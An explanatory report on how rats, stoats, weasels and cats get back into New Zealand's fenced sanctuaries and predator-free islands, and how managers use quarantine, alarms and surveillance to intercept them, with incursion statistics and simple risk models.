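People have let predators in by accident, usually by leaving a gate open. Day and MacGibbon also record cases in which people left a vehicle or platform so close to the fence that an animal could jump from it over the hood. At Riccarton Bush, a seven-hectare forest in Christchurch, a cat got in through an unspecified human error.

A popular walking track follows Zealandia's fence, and visitors have leaned mountain bikes and signs against it. Zealandia's *Help protect endangered species by protecting the fence* asks people not to do this "even just for a second", because a weasel or rat could use the object to get over the hood. In 1997, while the fence was being developed, the sanctuary's staff filmed a stoat using a side wall to climb a prototype.

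Peninsula fences such as Tāwharanui's are open at the ends, however well people maintain the rest. Day and MacGibbon report that rats and white-tailed deer got around the ends of a 2.2 km fence at Horseshoe Bay within about a year, and that the builders planned to modify those ends to stop rodents. Seventeen years later, Innes still thought that managers of peninsula sanctuaries could not close off the ends, which also makes it harder to clear the sanctuary in the first place.

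Deliberate damage is rarer. In October 2020 a member of the public found a hole 15 cm high and 10 cm wide in Zealandia's fence, apparently cut with a power tool. A rat, stoat or weasel could have walked through it, and many of the birds inside were just starting to breed.

A person with the right tool can easily get through stainless steel mesh that withstands teeth and claws. Zealandia's staff checked the fence very often but could not say exactly when the damage happened. They thought it was most likely over the weekend, according to Scoop's *Rare And Threatened Species Put At Risk By Vandalism Of Zealandia’s Fence*, so the hole may have been open for a day or more before anyone noticed. The sanctuary called the police, set lines of traps and cameras inside in case anything had entered, and began considering security cameras.

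### How quickly animals find a gap

The danger from an opening depends on how many animals are nearby and how readily they use it. *Estimating the potential for reinvasion by mammalian pests through pest-exclusion fencing* (Connolly, Day and King, 2009) measured both at Maungatautari. Day worked for the fence company Xcluder, which lent the team equipment and a quad bike. The company had an interest in the result, although finding that animals quickly exploit any gap does not make its fence look better.

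The study grew out of Connolly's (2008) master's thesis, *The Potential for Re-Invasion by Mammalian Pests at Maungatautari Ecological Island*, which gives more detail. The researchers filmed the outside of the fence during one summer and one winter, at sites next to forest and next to pasture. They also simulated breaches at these sites, some resembling damage from a falling tree and others a hole scoured by a flood.

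The cameras recorded 788 sightings of introduced mammals in summer and 428 in winter. Animals reached 95% of the simulated breaches within 24 hours in summer and 92.5% in winter. They were more likely to enter in summer, and rodents were the most likely to enter. The type of breach did not significantly affect the number of sightings.

Sightings at the foot of the fence may understate the danger. Ship rats travelled and fed inside the curl of the steel hood far more than on the ground, so they may reach damage high on the fence before they find a hole at its base. Stoats, weasels and ferrets rarely appeared, but they almost always went in when they came to a breach.

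The researchers used these observations to model how the risk grows while a breach stays open. They estimated a 99% chance that at least one introduced mammal would enter within 24 hours in summer, and 85% in winter.

The summer figure is probably a little too high, because an animal has to reach a breach before it can enter, and animals reached only 95% of the simulated breaches in a day. Even so, a gap left open overnight in summer will very probably let something in.

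### Maungatautari's alarm and the 90-minute rule

Since staff can't prevent every breach, they try to reach each one before an animal does. At Maungatautari, a surveillance wire runs along the top of the fence. If anything rests on the wire for more than three minutes, the system texts staff the location to within about a kilometre. Someone is always on call and has 90 minutes to respond. Waikato Regional Council says this limit comes from a study of how long pests typically take to get in, but it does not name the study.

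The system produces more than 110 alerts in an average year. Innes counted 129 callouts in 2021/22 and 110 in 2022/23. Most are minor. The most common cause is fallen fronds of ponga, a tree fern, but birds, stick insects and wētā (large native insects) have also set off the alarm. Even the record 22 breaches would account for only a fifth of a typical year's alerts. Staff must still check every alert, because the message doesn't show whether a frond or a 700-year-old tree is lying on the wire.

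The alarm runs on solar power, so in the cloudy winter months staff spend a lot of time charging and changing batteries to keep it on. Its wire runs along the top of the fence and won't detect a hole low in the mesh, like the one at Zealandia, or soil washed out from underneath. Staff therefore also inspect the fence, and they maintain a vehicle track all the way around it. The track crosses land belonging to some of the 22 neighbours they deal with for access.

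The figures from Connolly and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what the 90-minute rule achieves. Suppose the hazard is constant, meaning that an animal is equally likely to enter in any minute while the breach is open. Ninety minutes is one-sixteenth of a day. If *P* is the chance of an entry within 24 hours, the chance of an entry within 90 minutes is:

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/16)

In summer *P* is 0.99, which gives about a 25% chance within 90 minutes. In winter *P* is 0.85, which gives about 11%. If the true full-day figure for summer were 0.95, the 90-minute chance would be about 17%.

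The same method gives a gap left open for six hours a 68% chance of letting an animal in during summer and a 38% chance in winter. A fast response therefore prevents most entries but leaves a real risk each time a gap opens.

The hazard is higher at night, when most of these animals are active. Excluding rabbits and hares, more than 95% of the sightings in Connolly's thesis were after dark. If all the risk fell at night, the chance of an entry in any 90 minutes of darkness would be about 54% for a nine-hour summer night and about 18% for a 14-hour winter night. Staff may therefore have until dusk to close a gap safely if a tree falls at noon, but even a crew that arrives on time may be too late if it falls at midnight in January.

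Other simplifications make the risk look lower or higher than it is. The 90 minutes covers only the response, and a crew then needs time to put up a temporary fence, so a breach can stay open for longer. The model also counts any introduced mammal, including mice, which already live inside most of Maungatautari, so another one entering makes little difference there. The chance that a rat, stoat or cat gets in is lower than the total.

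Maungatautari's early record looks better than the calculation predicts. Of the 12 events that Day and MacGibbon list, three led to a known entry, and in all three the gap stayed open between six and 24 hours. They report no entries when staff responded within three hours. If staff reached the other nine openings in exactly three hours, and the chance of entry per hour was constant, two to four of those openings should have let something in.

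The record supports responding quickly, but nine events are too few to show that three hours is safe. Some of them may have happened during the day, and other animals may have entered unseen and left again, as four of the six released rats did.

When a tree breaks Maungatautari's fence, staff put up a temporary barrier until they can fully repair the fence. They also immediately begin six weeks of trapping and monitoring within 500 m of the gap, in case anything got in.

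## How often do predators get back in?

The rate depends on whether one counts breaches, incursions or reinvasions. A breach is an opening in a barrier, whether or not anything comes through it. An incursion is the arrival of one or more predators inside a refuge, and a reinvasion is an incursion that leads to a breeding population. Three of the 12 early breaches at Maungatautari led to a known incursion. Many incursions never become reinvasions because the newcomer dies, leaves or finds no mate, or managers catch it first.

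Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research ranks the refuges by how often predators return. Remote islands have the fewest returns, followed by nearshore islands, ring-fenced sanctuaries, fenced peninsulas and unfenced sites. The counts mostly support this order, but nearshore islands vary widely, and predators return to some of them more often than to ring-fenced sanctuaries.

### How rats and mice reach islands

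Russell and Clout's *Rodent incursions on New Zealand islands* lists 42 occasions up to 2005 on which rats or mice reached an island but did not spread across it. The list covers 27 islands. Norway rats account for 16 of the arrivals, mice for 14 and ship rats for three. The other nine were rats of unidentified species.

Russell and Clout attribute all the mouse incursions to stores and equipment that people brought ashore, which is how mice reach islands far beyond any rodent's swimming range. In 1972 a pregnant mouse came ashore in stores on Raoul Island, 900 km from the mainland, and was killed. On Mangere, in the Chatham Islands, an adult female and a nest of young arrived in equipment landed by dinghy. Seven of the 42 records come from six islands more than 100 km offshore.

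Rats also reach islands by boat. In 1996 or 1997, a rat swam from a moored fishing vessel to Pitt Island, which is 850 km from the mainland. In the 1950s, another jumped onto the subantarctic Snares from a boat that was landing a scientific party. Distance from the mainland therefore offers little protection if vessels can anchor close to shore.

Norway rats can comfortably swim up to 1 km, and occasionally cross 2 km of water where mudflats, rocks or tides help them. Ship rats probably reinvaded two islands, Motutapere and Tawhitinui, by swimming about 500 m through calm water, which is farther than people had thought they could swim.

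People could also release predators on purpose. Innes, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Role of predator-proof fences in restoring New Zealand's biodiversity*, name such sabotage as a threat even to very remote islands, but Russell and Clout list no case of it. The closest is an accident in 2005, when a rat from a controlled release on one island escaped to the neighbouring island.

### Which islands rats reinvade

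*The eradication of mammals from New Zealand islands* (Clout and Russell, 2006) lists the cases in which a new population established itself after a successful clearance. Innes and colleagues put the number at 28, but the table has 26 entries. Norway rats account for 19, ship rats for four, stoats for two and cats for one.

Clout and Russell also counted 218 successful eradications by the end of 2004, about eight for every reinvasion. The worldwide record compiled by Spatz and colleagues gives a similar ratio. The risk for rats alone was higher, because the 218 include eradications of goats, cattle and other animals that are unlikely to return on their own.

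Ten of the 26 reinvasions happened on two small islands, Motuhoropapa and Otata, in the Noises group near Auckland. The other 16 were spread over 14 islands. Norway rats reinvaded Motuhoropapa six times between 1981 and 2002. They returned one to five years after each clearance, three years on average. They most probably swam from Rakino, an island more than 2 km away, which managers cleared in 2002.

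The Noises are in the Hauraki Gulf, which has about 30 island groups, many of them inhabited. Predator Free NZ's *Mammal-free islands* quotes a review of the Gulf's defences by Bassett and colleagues (2016), which concluded that all but one incursion since 2000 had stopped short of a full reinvasion. That is hard to reconcile with Clout and Russell's table, which lists four reinvasions on the Noises alone in 2001 and 2002. The two papers may define reinvasion differently. It can be hard to say when a few rats have become a population on a nine-hectare island like Motuhoropapa.

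According to the Department of Conservation's *Threats to the Hauraki Gulf islands*, none of the Gulf's pest-free islands is within swimming distance of rodents, so rodents are now most likely to arrive as stowaways in boats, luggage or freight. But when rats turned up in 2024 on Te Haupa, a small island in the Gulf, nobody knew how they had got there. Scoop's *DOC Response To Pest Incursion On Te Haupa/Saddle Island In Full Swing* mentions both swimming and boats as possibilities.

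Ulva Island, 800 m from the rest of Rakiura, has one of the longer records of incursions. Russell and Clout list five in the seven years from 1997 to 2003, about 0.7 a year, involving six Norway rats. None of these incursions led to a breeding population in that time.

Rats still reach Ulva. In January 2026 staff found a dead rat in a trap, according to the Department of Conservation. They found no others in two months of extra searching and wound down the response in early March. On 13 March a camera recorded another rat, and staff have since trapped two. The rats may have arrived together or separately, so these could be one incursion or several.

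### Stoats on islands

For years managers thought stoats could swim no farther than about 1.5 km, so they saw no need to look for them on islands beyond that distance. The estimate was partly circular, because when reviewers found stoats established on a more distant island, they assumed people had taken them there and left that island out.

Two arrivals undermined the assumption that distance would keep stoats off these islands. In 2010, a male appeared on Rangitoto, 3 km offshore, a year after the island was cleared of predators. Genetic tests showed it came from the mainland. A female reached Kapiti, 5 km offshore, probably in 2009, and founded a population when her offspring mated with each other. Conservation authorities argued over whether she could have swum that far.

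In *Swimming capabilities of stoats and the threat to inshore sanctuaries*, King, Veale and colleagues tested nine captive stoats, one at a time, in a tank with a continuous current. Four swam strongly for more than an hour, including a female that covered 1.8 km in nearly two hours. One male could rest by floating almost motionless for up to five minutes.

None of the nine swam 3 km, but they had been in captivity for at least a year, and the tide can help a wild stoat. King and colleagues note that a current from the mouth of the Tāmaki River runs towards Rangitoto at 0.3 metres per second, or about 1.1 km per hour. A stoat paddling at 1 km per hour with that current would cover 3 km in about an hour and a half, less time than the female swam. With the same help, 5 km would take about two hours and 20 minutes, longer than any of the nine lasted. The trials therefore suggest that a swim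 to Rangitoto is plausible and a swim to Kapiti is less certain. King and colleagues recommend treating every island within 3 to 5 km of the mainland as at risk.

*Modelling the distribution of stoats on New Zealand offshore islands* (Veale, Hannaford and colleagues, 2012) analysed records of stoats, which had been detected on at least 90 islands. An island's size and its distance from the nearest source of stoats predicted very well whether it had a record. Wharves and human settlement made no significant difference, which suggests that stoats reach islands by swimming rather than by boat.

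The model gives a better than even chance that stoats have reached a 50-hectare island if the swim is less than 1.75 km, or an island of more than 1,000 hectares if the swim is up to 3 km. It gave Rotoroa, in the Hauraki Gulf, a 92% chance, although nobody had recorded a stoat there. By the time the paper appeared, somebody had found possible stoat footprints on the island.

Those are the probabilities that stoats have reached an island at any time since people brought them to New Zealand in 1884, not yearly risks. For a rate, Veale and colleagues cite Elliott and colleagues (2010), who studied small islands in Fiordland, in the far south-west. Stoats reached islands more than 500 m offshore much less often, but the expected rate was still about one stoat per island every ten years.

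Maud Island, about 900 m offshore at the other end of the South Island, fits that figure. Pregnant females invaded it three times in the roughly 30 years after 1982. Stoats arrived more often on Motuoruhi, a 57-hectare island off the Coromandel Peninsula. Trappers removed eight stoats there in 2003 and caught five new arrivals over the next eight years, or about 0.6 a year. Trapping on the Coromandel islands suggests that stoats routinely swim more than a kilometre in search of food.

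Even if stoats reach an island only once every ten years on average, and arrivals are independent, the island has a 63% chance of at least one arrival within ten years and a better than 99% chance within 50. Almost every adult female is already pregnant, so one female can start a population.

Stoats also invaded three pest-free sanctuaries in the Hauraki Gulf within two years, according to GBIET's *Stoats in the Gulf*, an undated article by a researcher who helped with the swimming trials.

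### Ring fences

The most complete account of ring fences is still the one Innes and colleagues wrote in 2012 to answer critics of fenced sanctuaries. They knew of no case in which possums, ferrets, hedgehogs or Norway rats had got back into a ring-fenced sanctuary, unless somebody deliberately let them in. The same was true of rabbits, hares, deer, goats, sheep and cattle. Stoats and weasels had returned very rarely, and ship rats more often but still infrequently. Innes and colleagues call the sanctuaries "pest-resistant rather than pest-proof".

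This record was good but short, because every fenced sanctuary of more than 60 hectares except Zealandia dated from 2004 or later. Innes and colleagues do not report how many times predators got in, or say whether an animal had to breed to count as a reinvader. They also leave cats off the list of animals that had stayed out, and a cat had by then got into Riccarton Bush.

There seems to have been no similar survey since. Predators that get in can also breed. Rats, mice and weasels have all bred inside the fence at Brook Waimārama since the clearance, though the first rats may have survived the clearance rather than come in afterwards.

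Hawaiian fences have a worse record. *A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi* covers 12 fences completed between 2011 and 2023, some enclosing a site completely and others open at the ends. Predators got past all of them. In many cases rats and mice kept getting in or re-established completely, while cats and mongooses entered only occasionally. Staff usually inspected the fences four times a year or when an opportunity arose, and no fence had a remote alarm. Since an animal can find a gap within a day, a fence checked every three months is likely to let in more animals than one with Maungatautari's alarm.

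### Zealandia's weasels

Zealandia has the clearest public timeline of break-ins of any ring-fenced sanctuary, though for only one kind of predator. In October 2018 staff found mustelid footprints and then saw a weasel. Nobody had seen a mustelid there for about ten years, according to RNZ's *Weasel spotted at Zealandia* (2018). Traps killed weasels in 2019, in October 2023 and on or shortly before 1 August 2024.

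Then, in June 2025, traps killed four weasels in four days. A storm had brought a tree down on the fence the month before, and RNZ's *Bodies of four weasels found inside Zealandia eco-sanctuary* (2025) reports that the weasels might have got in then. But the sanctuary's Jo Ledington said staff did not know exactly how they had got in. Staff could not explain the 2024 weasel either. A weasel can get through a hole slightly wider than a thumb, and 1News's *Dead weasel found inside Zealandia wildlife sanctuary* (2024) reports the chief executive, Danielle Shanahan, saying that a falcon could even have dropped the 2024 animal.

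The four weasels in June 2025 very probably did not arrive independently, so counting them as one event makes sense. That gives five events in the 6.7 years from October 2018 to June 2025, or about 0.75 a year.

Five events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If arrivals are independent and the underlying rate is constant, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. An average of 1.6 events per 6.7 years would produce five or more only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 11.7 would produce five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 6.7 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.7 events a year. Weasels could therefore be passing the fence anywhere from once in five years to almost twice a year.

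The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. Counting from the first sighting exaggerates the rate because it guarantees an event on the first day. If the period includes the quiet decade before 2018, the five events are spread over 16.7 years and the rate falls to 0.3 a year, with an interval of about 0.1 to 0.7.

The higher figure may be the better guide to the future. If the rate had been constant for the whole 16.7 years, the chance of all five events falling in the last 6.7 would be about 1%. That calculation overstates the evidence for a rise, because the 6.7-year period was chosen after the events and starts exactly at the first one. Still, the rate may have risen, since Zealandia's fence was nearly 25 years old in 2025 and an ageing fence could let in more animals. Staff may also have become better at finding weasels they would once have missed.

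### Why every count is a minimum

Recorded rates leave out predators that get in undetected, which may die or leave the way they came. If a sanctuary detects half of the weasels that enter, a recorded rate of 0.75 a year means a true rate of 1.5.

None of the detection devices that Zealandia deployed after the tree fell had picked up the four weasels of June 2025. Ledington took this, along with the fresh bodies and recently checked traps, as a sign that the weasels had not been inside for long. The lack of detections could also mean that the devices are poor at detecting weasels. Most female weasels escape traps, so counting trapped bodies probably misses some of the animals best able to start a population.

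Islands provide more direct evidence of missed arrivals. At least six of Russell and Clout's 42 records are of rats found dead by chance outside traps, several of them on the shore. A harrier, a bird of prey, may have carried one of the dead rats to an island in Lake Rotorua. Russell and Clout also cite a parasite study that found signs of rodent incursions on nine islands.

### Tāwharanui's first five years

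Tāwharanui's managers removed seven species from the peninsula in 2004 but failed to remove mice, rabbits and hedgehogs. Over the next five years, every removed species except the ferret got back in. The table shows how many incursions the managers recorded and how many animals were involved.

| Predator | Incursions | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | More than 50 | At least 4 |
| Ship rat | At least 6 | At least 47 |
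| Norway rat | 6 | 10 |
| Rat, species unknown | 4 | 7 |
| Weasel | 4 | 4 |
| Possum | At least 3 | 9 |
| Stoat | 2 | 2 |
| Ferret | 0 | 0 |

Cats account for two-thirds of the incursions but very few of the individual animals, which suggests that a few cats came and went repeatedly. Excluding cats, there were at least 25 incursions in five years, or at least five a year.

Some of the 47 ship rats were born inside the sanctuary. In December 2007 tracking tunnels recorded rats at three places, and staff later caught young animals at one of them, which showed that rats were breeding. Genetic tests on 36 dead rats indicated that several founders had got in. The area managers had to treat as invaded grew to about 240 hectares, nearly half the sanctuary, before they removed the rats. This was the only reinvasion they recorded in the five years.

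Most of the intruders probably walked around the fence. At low tide, up to 60 m of beach is exposed beyond each end. But the park is also open to the public, with about 160,000 visitors a year, a campground for 260 people and a vehicle entrance with a single automatic gate. Some animals could have arrived in camping gear, through the gate or from boats pulled up on the beach, and managers could not prove that they all came by the same route.

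Stoats and weasels together made six of the incursions, or 1.2 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.6. This overlaps heavily with Zealandia's range, so we can't conclude from these two records that mustelids enter a peninsula more often than a ring-fenced sanctuary. The difference is clearer for possums and Norway rats, which both returned to Tāwharanui several times within five years. Innes and colleagues knew of no unassisted return by either to any ring-fenced sanctuary.

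### Comparing the refuges

The rates in the table below are only roughly comparable. They cover different predators, site sizes and amounts of searching, and some count only reinvasions while others count every incursion. No yearly rate is possible for remote islands, because the records are scattered over most of a century and depend on whether someone was there to notice.

| Type of refuge | Main route in | Recorded rate |
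|---|---|---|
| Remote island | Stowing away in stores or on boats | Seven rodent incursions on six islands, from before 1931 to 1998 (Russell and Clout) |
| Nearshore island: rats | Swimming, from land or from moored boats | Ulva: 0.7 incursions a year, 1997–2003; Motuhoropapa: reinvaded on average three years after each clearance, until 2002 |
| Nearshore island: stoats | Swimming | Fiordland islands more than 500 m out: about 0.1 a year; Motuoruhi: about 0.6 a year |
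| Ring fence | Damage or open gates, though often nobody knows | Zealandia, weasels only: 0.75 incursions a year from October 2018, or 0.3 including the decade before |
| Peninsula fence | Probably around the ends | Tāwharanui: at least five incursions a year, plus more than ten a year by cats |

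## How are newcomers intercepted and detected?

Managers use quarantine to stop people from bringing predators to a refuge, and surveillance to find any that get in. Quarantine can't stop a rat that swims or a stoat that comes through a hole in a fence, so even a refuge with perfect quarantine needs surveillance.

### From the packing room to the island

The *Island Biosecurity Best Practice Manual* (Roberts and Broome, 2008) advises Department of Conservation staff to set up as many lines of defence as practical. Supplies for a protected island should be checked in a packing store, on the wharf and again on arrival.

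Some islands, including Maud, admit only people with a permit. The Department of Conservation's *Quarantine Procedures* (2013) requires visitors to its islands near Wellington to wash and dry all clothing and equipment before the trip, scrub their boots in weak bleach, and take everything to a quarantine officer on the mainland. The officer checks pockets, Velcro, socks and the tongues of boots for seeds, soil and insects, and can refuse anything dirty. Visitors repack their food into clean containers while the officer watches, and nobody opens the containers until they are in a quarantine room on the island.

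Most of these checks look for things much smaller than a rat. Roberts and Broome reason that a system able to stop diseases and seeds will also stop rodents. That is plausible for a bag search, but a mouse can climb into a bag afterwards, so storage matters too. The packing store should have no dark corners and no unsealed hole wider than 5 mm, and very few people should hold keys. Staff also control rodents around the building. The department's Auckland store had one room for sorting goods and a separate clean room for those ready to ship, with a light to warn staff when the clean room's door was open.

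On the island, staff unpack the supplies in a pest-proof room with the door shut and traps set. Because a loose mouse is hard to catch, Roberts and Broome suggest hinging a sheet of plywood to the wall in each corner. The mouse runs behind the plywood, and somebody kicks the sheet shut.

Cruise passengers land several times on one trip to the subantarctic islands, so they repeat some of the checks. In its *Minimum impact code for the subantarctic islands*, the Department of Conservation asks them to check their daypacks for rodents, insects and seeds just before landing, and to scrub their boots with disinfectant before and after every landing.

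### Boats

Rats can also board boats directly, rather than in luggage. Russell, Towns and Clout (2008), in *Review of rat invasion biology*, list rats found on three of the department's vessels between 1995 and 2003. They recommend that every vessel visiting a rat-free island carry permanent traps or poison, and that nobody leave cargo unattended overnight. They also prefer ships to anchor offshore rather than tie up at a wharf. This makes it harder for rats to get ashore, although some have swum to islands from moored boats.

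In the Hauraki Gulf, commercial operators must hold a Pest Free Warrant, which Auckland Council phased in between 2021 and 2024. Before granting one, the council assesses the operator's precautions and what the operator tells customers, according to Auckland Council's *Pest seaweed*. A council adviser quoted by Scoop said more than 100 operators had one. The council has less control over private yachts because the warrant covers commercial vessels. Fiordland has stricter rules for private boats. Anyone taking their own boat to its islands needs a Clean Vessel Pass, according to the Department of Conservation's *Biosecurity checklist for visiting pest free islands*.

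### What quarantine catches

Roberts and Broome report that inspectors very commonly find seeds when they check bags. In April 2019 a dog detected plague skinks, an invasive Australian lizard, in potting mix bound for a school on Great Barrier Island, according to OurAuckland's *Pests under pressure in Hauraki Gulf* (2019). OurAuckland's *Paws, partners and pest-free ferries* (2025) reports that a ferry company refused to carry a muddy digger to Waiheke Island.

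Rodents turn up less often. OurAuckland's *Stowaway mouse snared by biosecurity dog* (2021) describes a crew that noticed that the fingers of a glove had been chewed and called the council. A dog found where the mouse was hiding, and a trap caught it before it could get ashore. The Department of Conservation's *Pest detection dog teams kept busy in City of Sails* reports that dog teams found mice, plague skinks and an ants' nest during one April's inspections around Auckland. Dog handlers also helped inspect more than 2,000 people, especially their bags, for a sports event on Motutapu and Rangitoto.

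These reports show that dogs, crews and inspectors can each stop some newcomers, but not how many get past, because nobody counts the mice an inspection misses. The mouse in the glove was already aboard a vessel, so it had got past any earlier check.

It is also hard to know how many rodents there are to catch. *Early Detection and Eradication of Invading Rats* (Russell, Clout and Towns, 2007) reports that officials found rats or signs of rats in 0.3% of 3,119 international arrivals in 2006–07. There were very few figures for local boats, which make most of the trips to refuges. If only one boat in 300 carries a rat, a quarantine team could go years without finding one, whether its methods are good or bad.

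Traps at a port can go a long time without catching anything. On the rat-free Pribilof Islands in Alaska, managers ran traps around the wharves for more than 450,000 trap-nights, starting in 1993. They caught six rats, or about one for every 75,000 nights that a trap was set. They also found three other rats, two in the mouths of foxes or beside them and one dead in cargo.

### Looking for intruders inside

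Inside the refuge, managers use several kinds of device, because a rat that avoids one may enter another. The table combines Roberts and Broome's advice with the layouts at two refuges. Russell, Beaven and colleagues (2008), in *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats*, describe the network on 259-hectare Ulva Island. Predator Free Wellington's *Making biosecurity smarter, not just bigger* describes the one on Miramar, a suburban peninsula that the project has cleared of rats.

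| Method | Layout | Checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking tunnels | 1–2 devices per hectare on small islands; 10–20 tunnels in all on remote ones | At least four times a year; on remote islands, during each visit | Insects and native animals can cover the cards with prints |
| Wax tags, which record tooth marks | Alongside tunnels | With the tunnels | A well-fed rat may ignore them |
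| Kill traps | Ulva: 52 | Monthly | Some rats won't enter; Norway rats can escape from some models |
| Poison stations | Ulva: 17 | Monthly | Old bait is less appealing, and there may be no body to find |
| Chew cards | Miramar: fill gaps between cameras, to give up to one device per hectare | Every three weeks to monthly | Mice can eat a card within days |
| Cameras | Miramar: one per 1.6 hectares where risk is high, one per 6.2 where it is moderate | Every three weeks to monthly | Expensive, and a badly placed camera sees nothing |
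| Dogs | Miramar: places with past detections or good rat habitat | Every one to six months, depending on risk | Scent fades, and a handler can misread the dog |
| Public reports | Wherever people live or visit | Continuous | Little use on an island with no people |

The interval between checks matters less for a trap than for a tracking tunnel, because a trap can kill a rat on any night but a footprint is no use until somebody reads the card. Even with traps, long intervals can delay the search for other animals. Scoop published a report of a rodent that had been dead for at least two weeks when somebody found it on an island used as a nursery for young kiwi. Any other rodents that arrived with it had that long to spread out.

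In their review, Russell and colleagues recommend that managers check islands at least every six months. They modelled the descendants of one pregnant Norway rat and found rapid growth within a year, as her young and then their young began to breed. Rats take about two years to fill a large island, so managers who check every six months can miss them once or twice and still find them in time. Small islands leave less time. Pacific rats had spread across all 90 hectares of Coppermine nine months after a supposed eradication.

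Dogs can search places where nobody has put a device. They rarely signal a rodent that isn't there, but they can miss one. Russell and colleagues thought the dogs' accuracy would be extremely difficult to measure. Predator Free Wellington is now trying to measure it using its own dog team's records.

### How Wellington learned that its network was too thin

Predator Free Wellington has tested how few cameras it could manage with on Miramar, to free up staff to clear other suburbs. Over about a year, it cut the number from one per hectare to at most one per five hectares, and checked them every four to five weeks.

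In May 2025 a member of the public reported signs of a rat in Maupuia, one of Miramar's suburbs. Staff found that ship rats had already bred and spread over about 40 hectares. They eventually removed 39 rats. At the reduced camera density, those 40 hectares would have had at most about eight cameras.

The project has since put more devices in high-risk areas, using records of past rat activity to decide where they go. Cameras have now detected rats five times in places where staff had seen none in three years of monitoring. That suggests better placement helps, though the project also changed the number of devices at the same time.

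In moderate-risk areas, which have gone a year without a detection, the new plan still has only one device (a chew card or camera) per five hectares. That is about the density that failed in Maupuia. The project is relying on better placement, and on dog searches every three to six months, to compensate for the low density.

The Department of Conservation reports that Predator Free Russell has also begun removing traps from some areas because there is nothing left to catch. Fewer traps also reduce the chance of noticing when rats return.

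### The rat that evaded capture for 18 weeks

In November 2004, researchers put a radio collar on a male Norway rat and released it on Motuhoropapa, the nine-hectare island that rats had reinvaded six times. The *Supplementary Methods* to *Intercepting the first rat ashore* (Russell, Towns and colleagues, 2005) list what they did to catch it.

The researchers gave the rat 26 days to settle, then set up 15 stations, 25 m apart, across its home range. Each station had a trap, a tracking tunnel and a wax tag, all baited. This was about 90 devices per hectare, compared with the usual one or two. For eight nights the collar showed that the rat stayed near the stations and was probably passing them. On the last three nights the researchers also set five traps around its den, baited with salmon and salami. None of this caught the rat, and neither did the trained dogs they brought in later.

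After ten weeks the researchers lost the rat's radio signal. Droppings then appeared on Otata, an island about 400 m away across open water, and their DNA matched a sample from the rat's tail. Otata had its own network of bait stations and tracking tunnels, but nobody had maintained it. A trap baited with fresh penguin meat caught the rat 18 weeks after its release, according to Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005).

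This was only one animal, and it may have learned to avoid traps because the researchers had already caught it once. But the test was easier than a real incursion in one respect, because the researchers could use the collar to work out where to look for ten weeks.

Russell and colleagues released 15 more male Norway rats, one at a time, on Ulva, Motuhoropapa and a third island, Hawere. Counting the first rat, 13 releases succeeded, and the researchers intercepted about half of those rats within two weeks. Among the rats they eventually intercepted, the median time was 4.5 days, but a few took much longer, which raised the mean to 13.8 days. One rat moved into a building on Ulva and avoided extra traps for two months, until its collar failed.

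The researchers found no evidence that a rat's chance of being caught changed from day to day. But if that chance were constant and the same for every rat, a mean of 13.8 days would imply a median of about 9.6. The observed median was much lower, which suggests that some rats are easy to catch and others very hard, though 13 rats are too few to be sure. If so, leaving the same traps out for longer may not catch the difficult ones. Changing the method sometimes worked. One rat avoided every trap but ate poison mixed with peanut butter, and dogs found its body.

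### Six ship rats at Maungatautari

In 2006, researchers ran a similar test at Maungatautari. They fitted radio transmitters to six ship rats that had been living beside the fence and released them inside it. Four jumped back out, two of them within a day. The researchers poisoned the other two after 8 and 31 days.

Tracking tunnels stood 50 m apart inside the section, but only three of the six rats made prints in them, according to Sanctuaries NZ. With so few animals, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The two rats that left within a day had little time to find a tunnel, so a rat that stayed might be easier to detect.

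All six rats travelled along the top of the fence near the release point, where a network of tunnels on the ground would miss them. The researchers therefore recommend setting traps both on top of the fence and on the ground nearby after a breach. Rats that didn't leave at once stayed within about 50 m for three days, then began moving up to 500 m in a night. The fence's alarm wire can help because it shows roughly where an animal may have entered.

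These experiments used only male rats, to avoid starting a population. The results therefore don't show how a pregnant female would behave, though she would be the most dangerous newcomer.

### Why one rat is harder to find than many

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose each rat has a 5% chance of entering a device on a given night. With 50 rats, and if each behaves independently, the chance that at least one enters is:

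1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 92%

With one rat, the chance of detection is 5%. A network that easily detects an established population may therefore be very unlikely to detect a newcomer, and a week without a detection is weak evidence that the refuge is clear.

A lone rat may also be less likely to enter a trap or tunnel than a rat living among many others. These devices attract rats with food, which is already plentiful in a refuge without rats. The rat that ate the poisoned peanut butter on Motuhoropapa had gained a third of its body weight in 49 days, so it had little reason to risk entering a strange box for food.

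Many rats avoid unfamiliar objects in a familiar place, a habit biologists call neophobia. Everything is unfamiliar to a newcomer, so a trap already in place may not stand out, but a trap set after the rat has settled is the only new object. This may explain why permanent networks did better in the release experiments than devices that researchers set out afterwards. It may also explain why 90 devices per hectare did not help, and why Russell and colleagues recommend one or two per hectare over a wide area.

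Newcomers also roam, so a search around the landing place can miss them. Some rats on Ulva moved more than a kilometre from the wharf within a week. A single animal leaves few droppings and little scent, and dogs in the experiments probably reacted only to scent less than a week old.

### Dividing a budget between quarantine and surveillance

Managers have to decide how much to spend on stopping arrivals and how much on finding them. In *Protecting islands from pest invasion*, Moore, Rout and colleagues model this choice for an island that is free of a pest but could be invaded. Quarantine reduces the chance that the pest arrives. Surveillance finds it sooner, when it is cheaper to remove and has done less damage. The best plan has the lowest total cost, including the damage.

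In simplified form, the yearly cost is:

*Q* + *V* + *a* × *L*

Here *Q* is spending on quarantine and *V* is spending on surveillance. The expected number of incursions a year, *a*, falls as *Q* rises. The average loss from each incursion, *L*, falls as *V* rises.

Moore and colleagues found that paying for both quarantine and surveillance is seldom the best choice. To see why, suppose a pest arrives once every two years on average and does $200,000 of damage if nobody finds it early. Quarantine costs $30,000 a year and halves the number of arrivals. Surveillance also costs $30,000 a year and finds every arrival early. The table shows the total yearly cost if early detection cuts the damage to $40,000 per arrival, and if it cuts it only to $160,000.

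| Plan | Loss of $40,000 if found early | Loss of $160,000 if found early |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Quarantine only | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Surveillance only | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Both | $70,000 | $100,000 |

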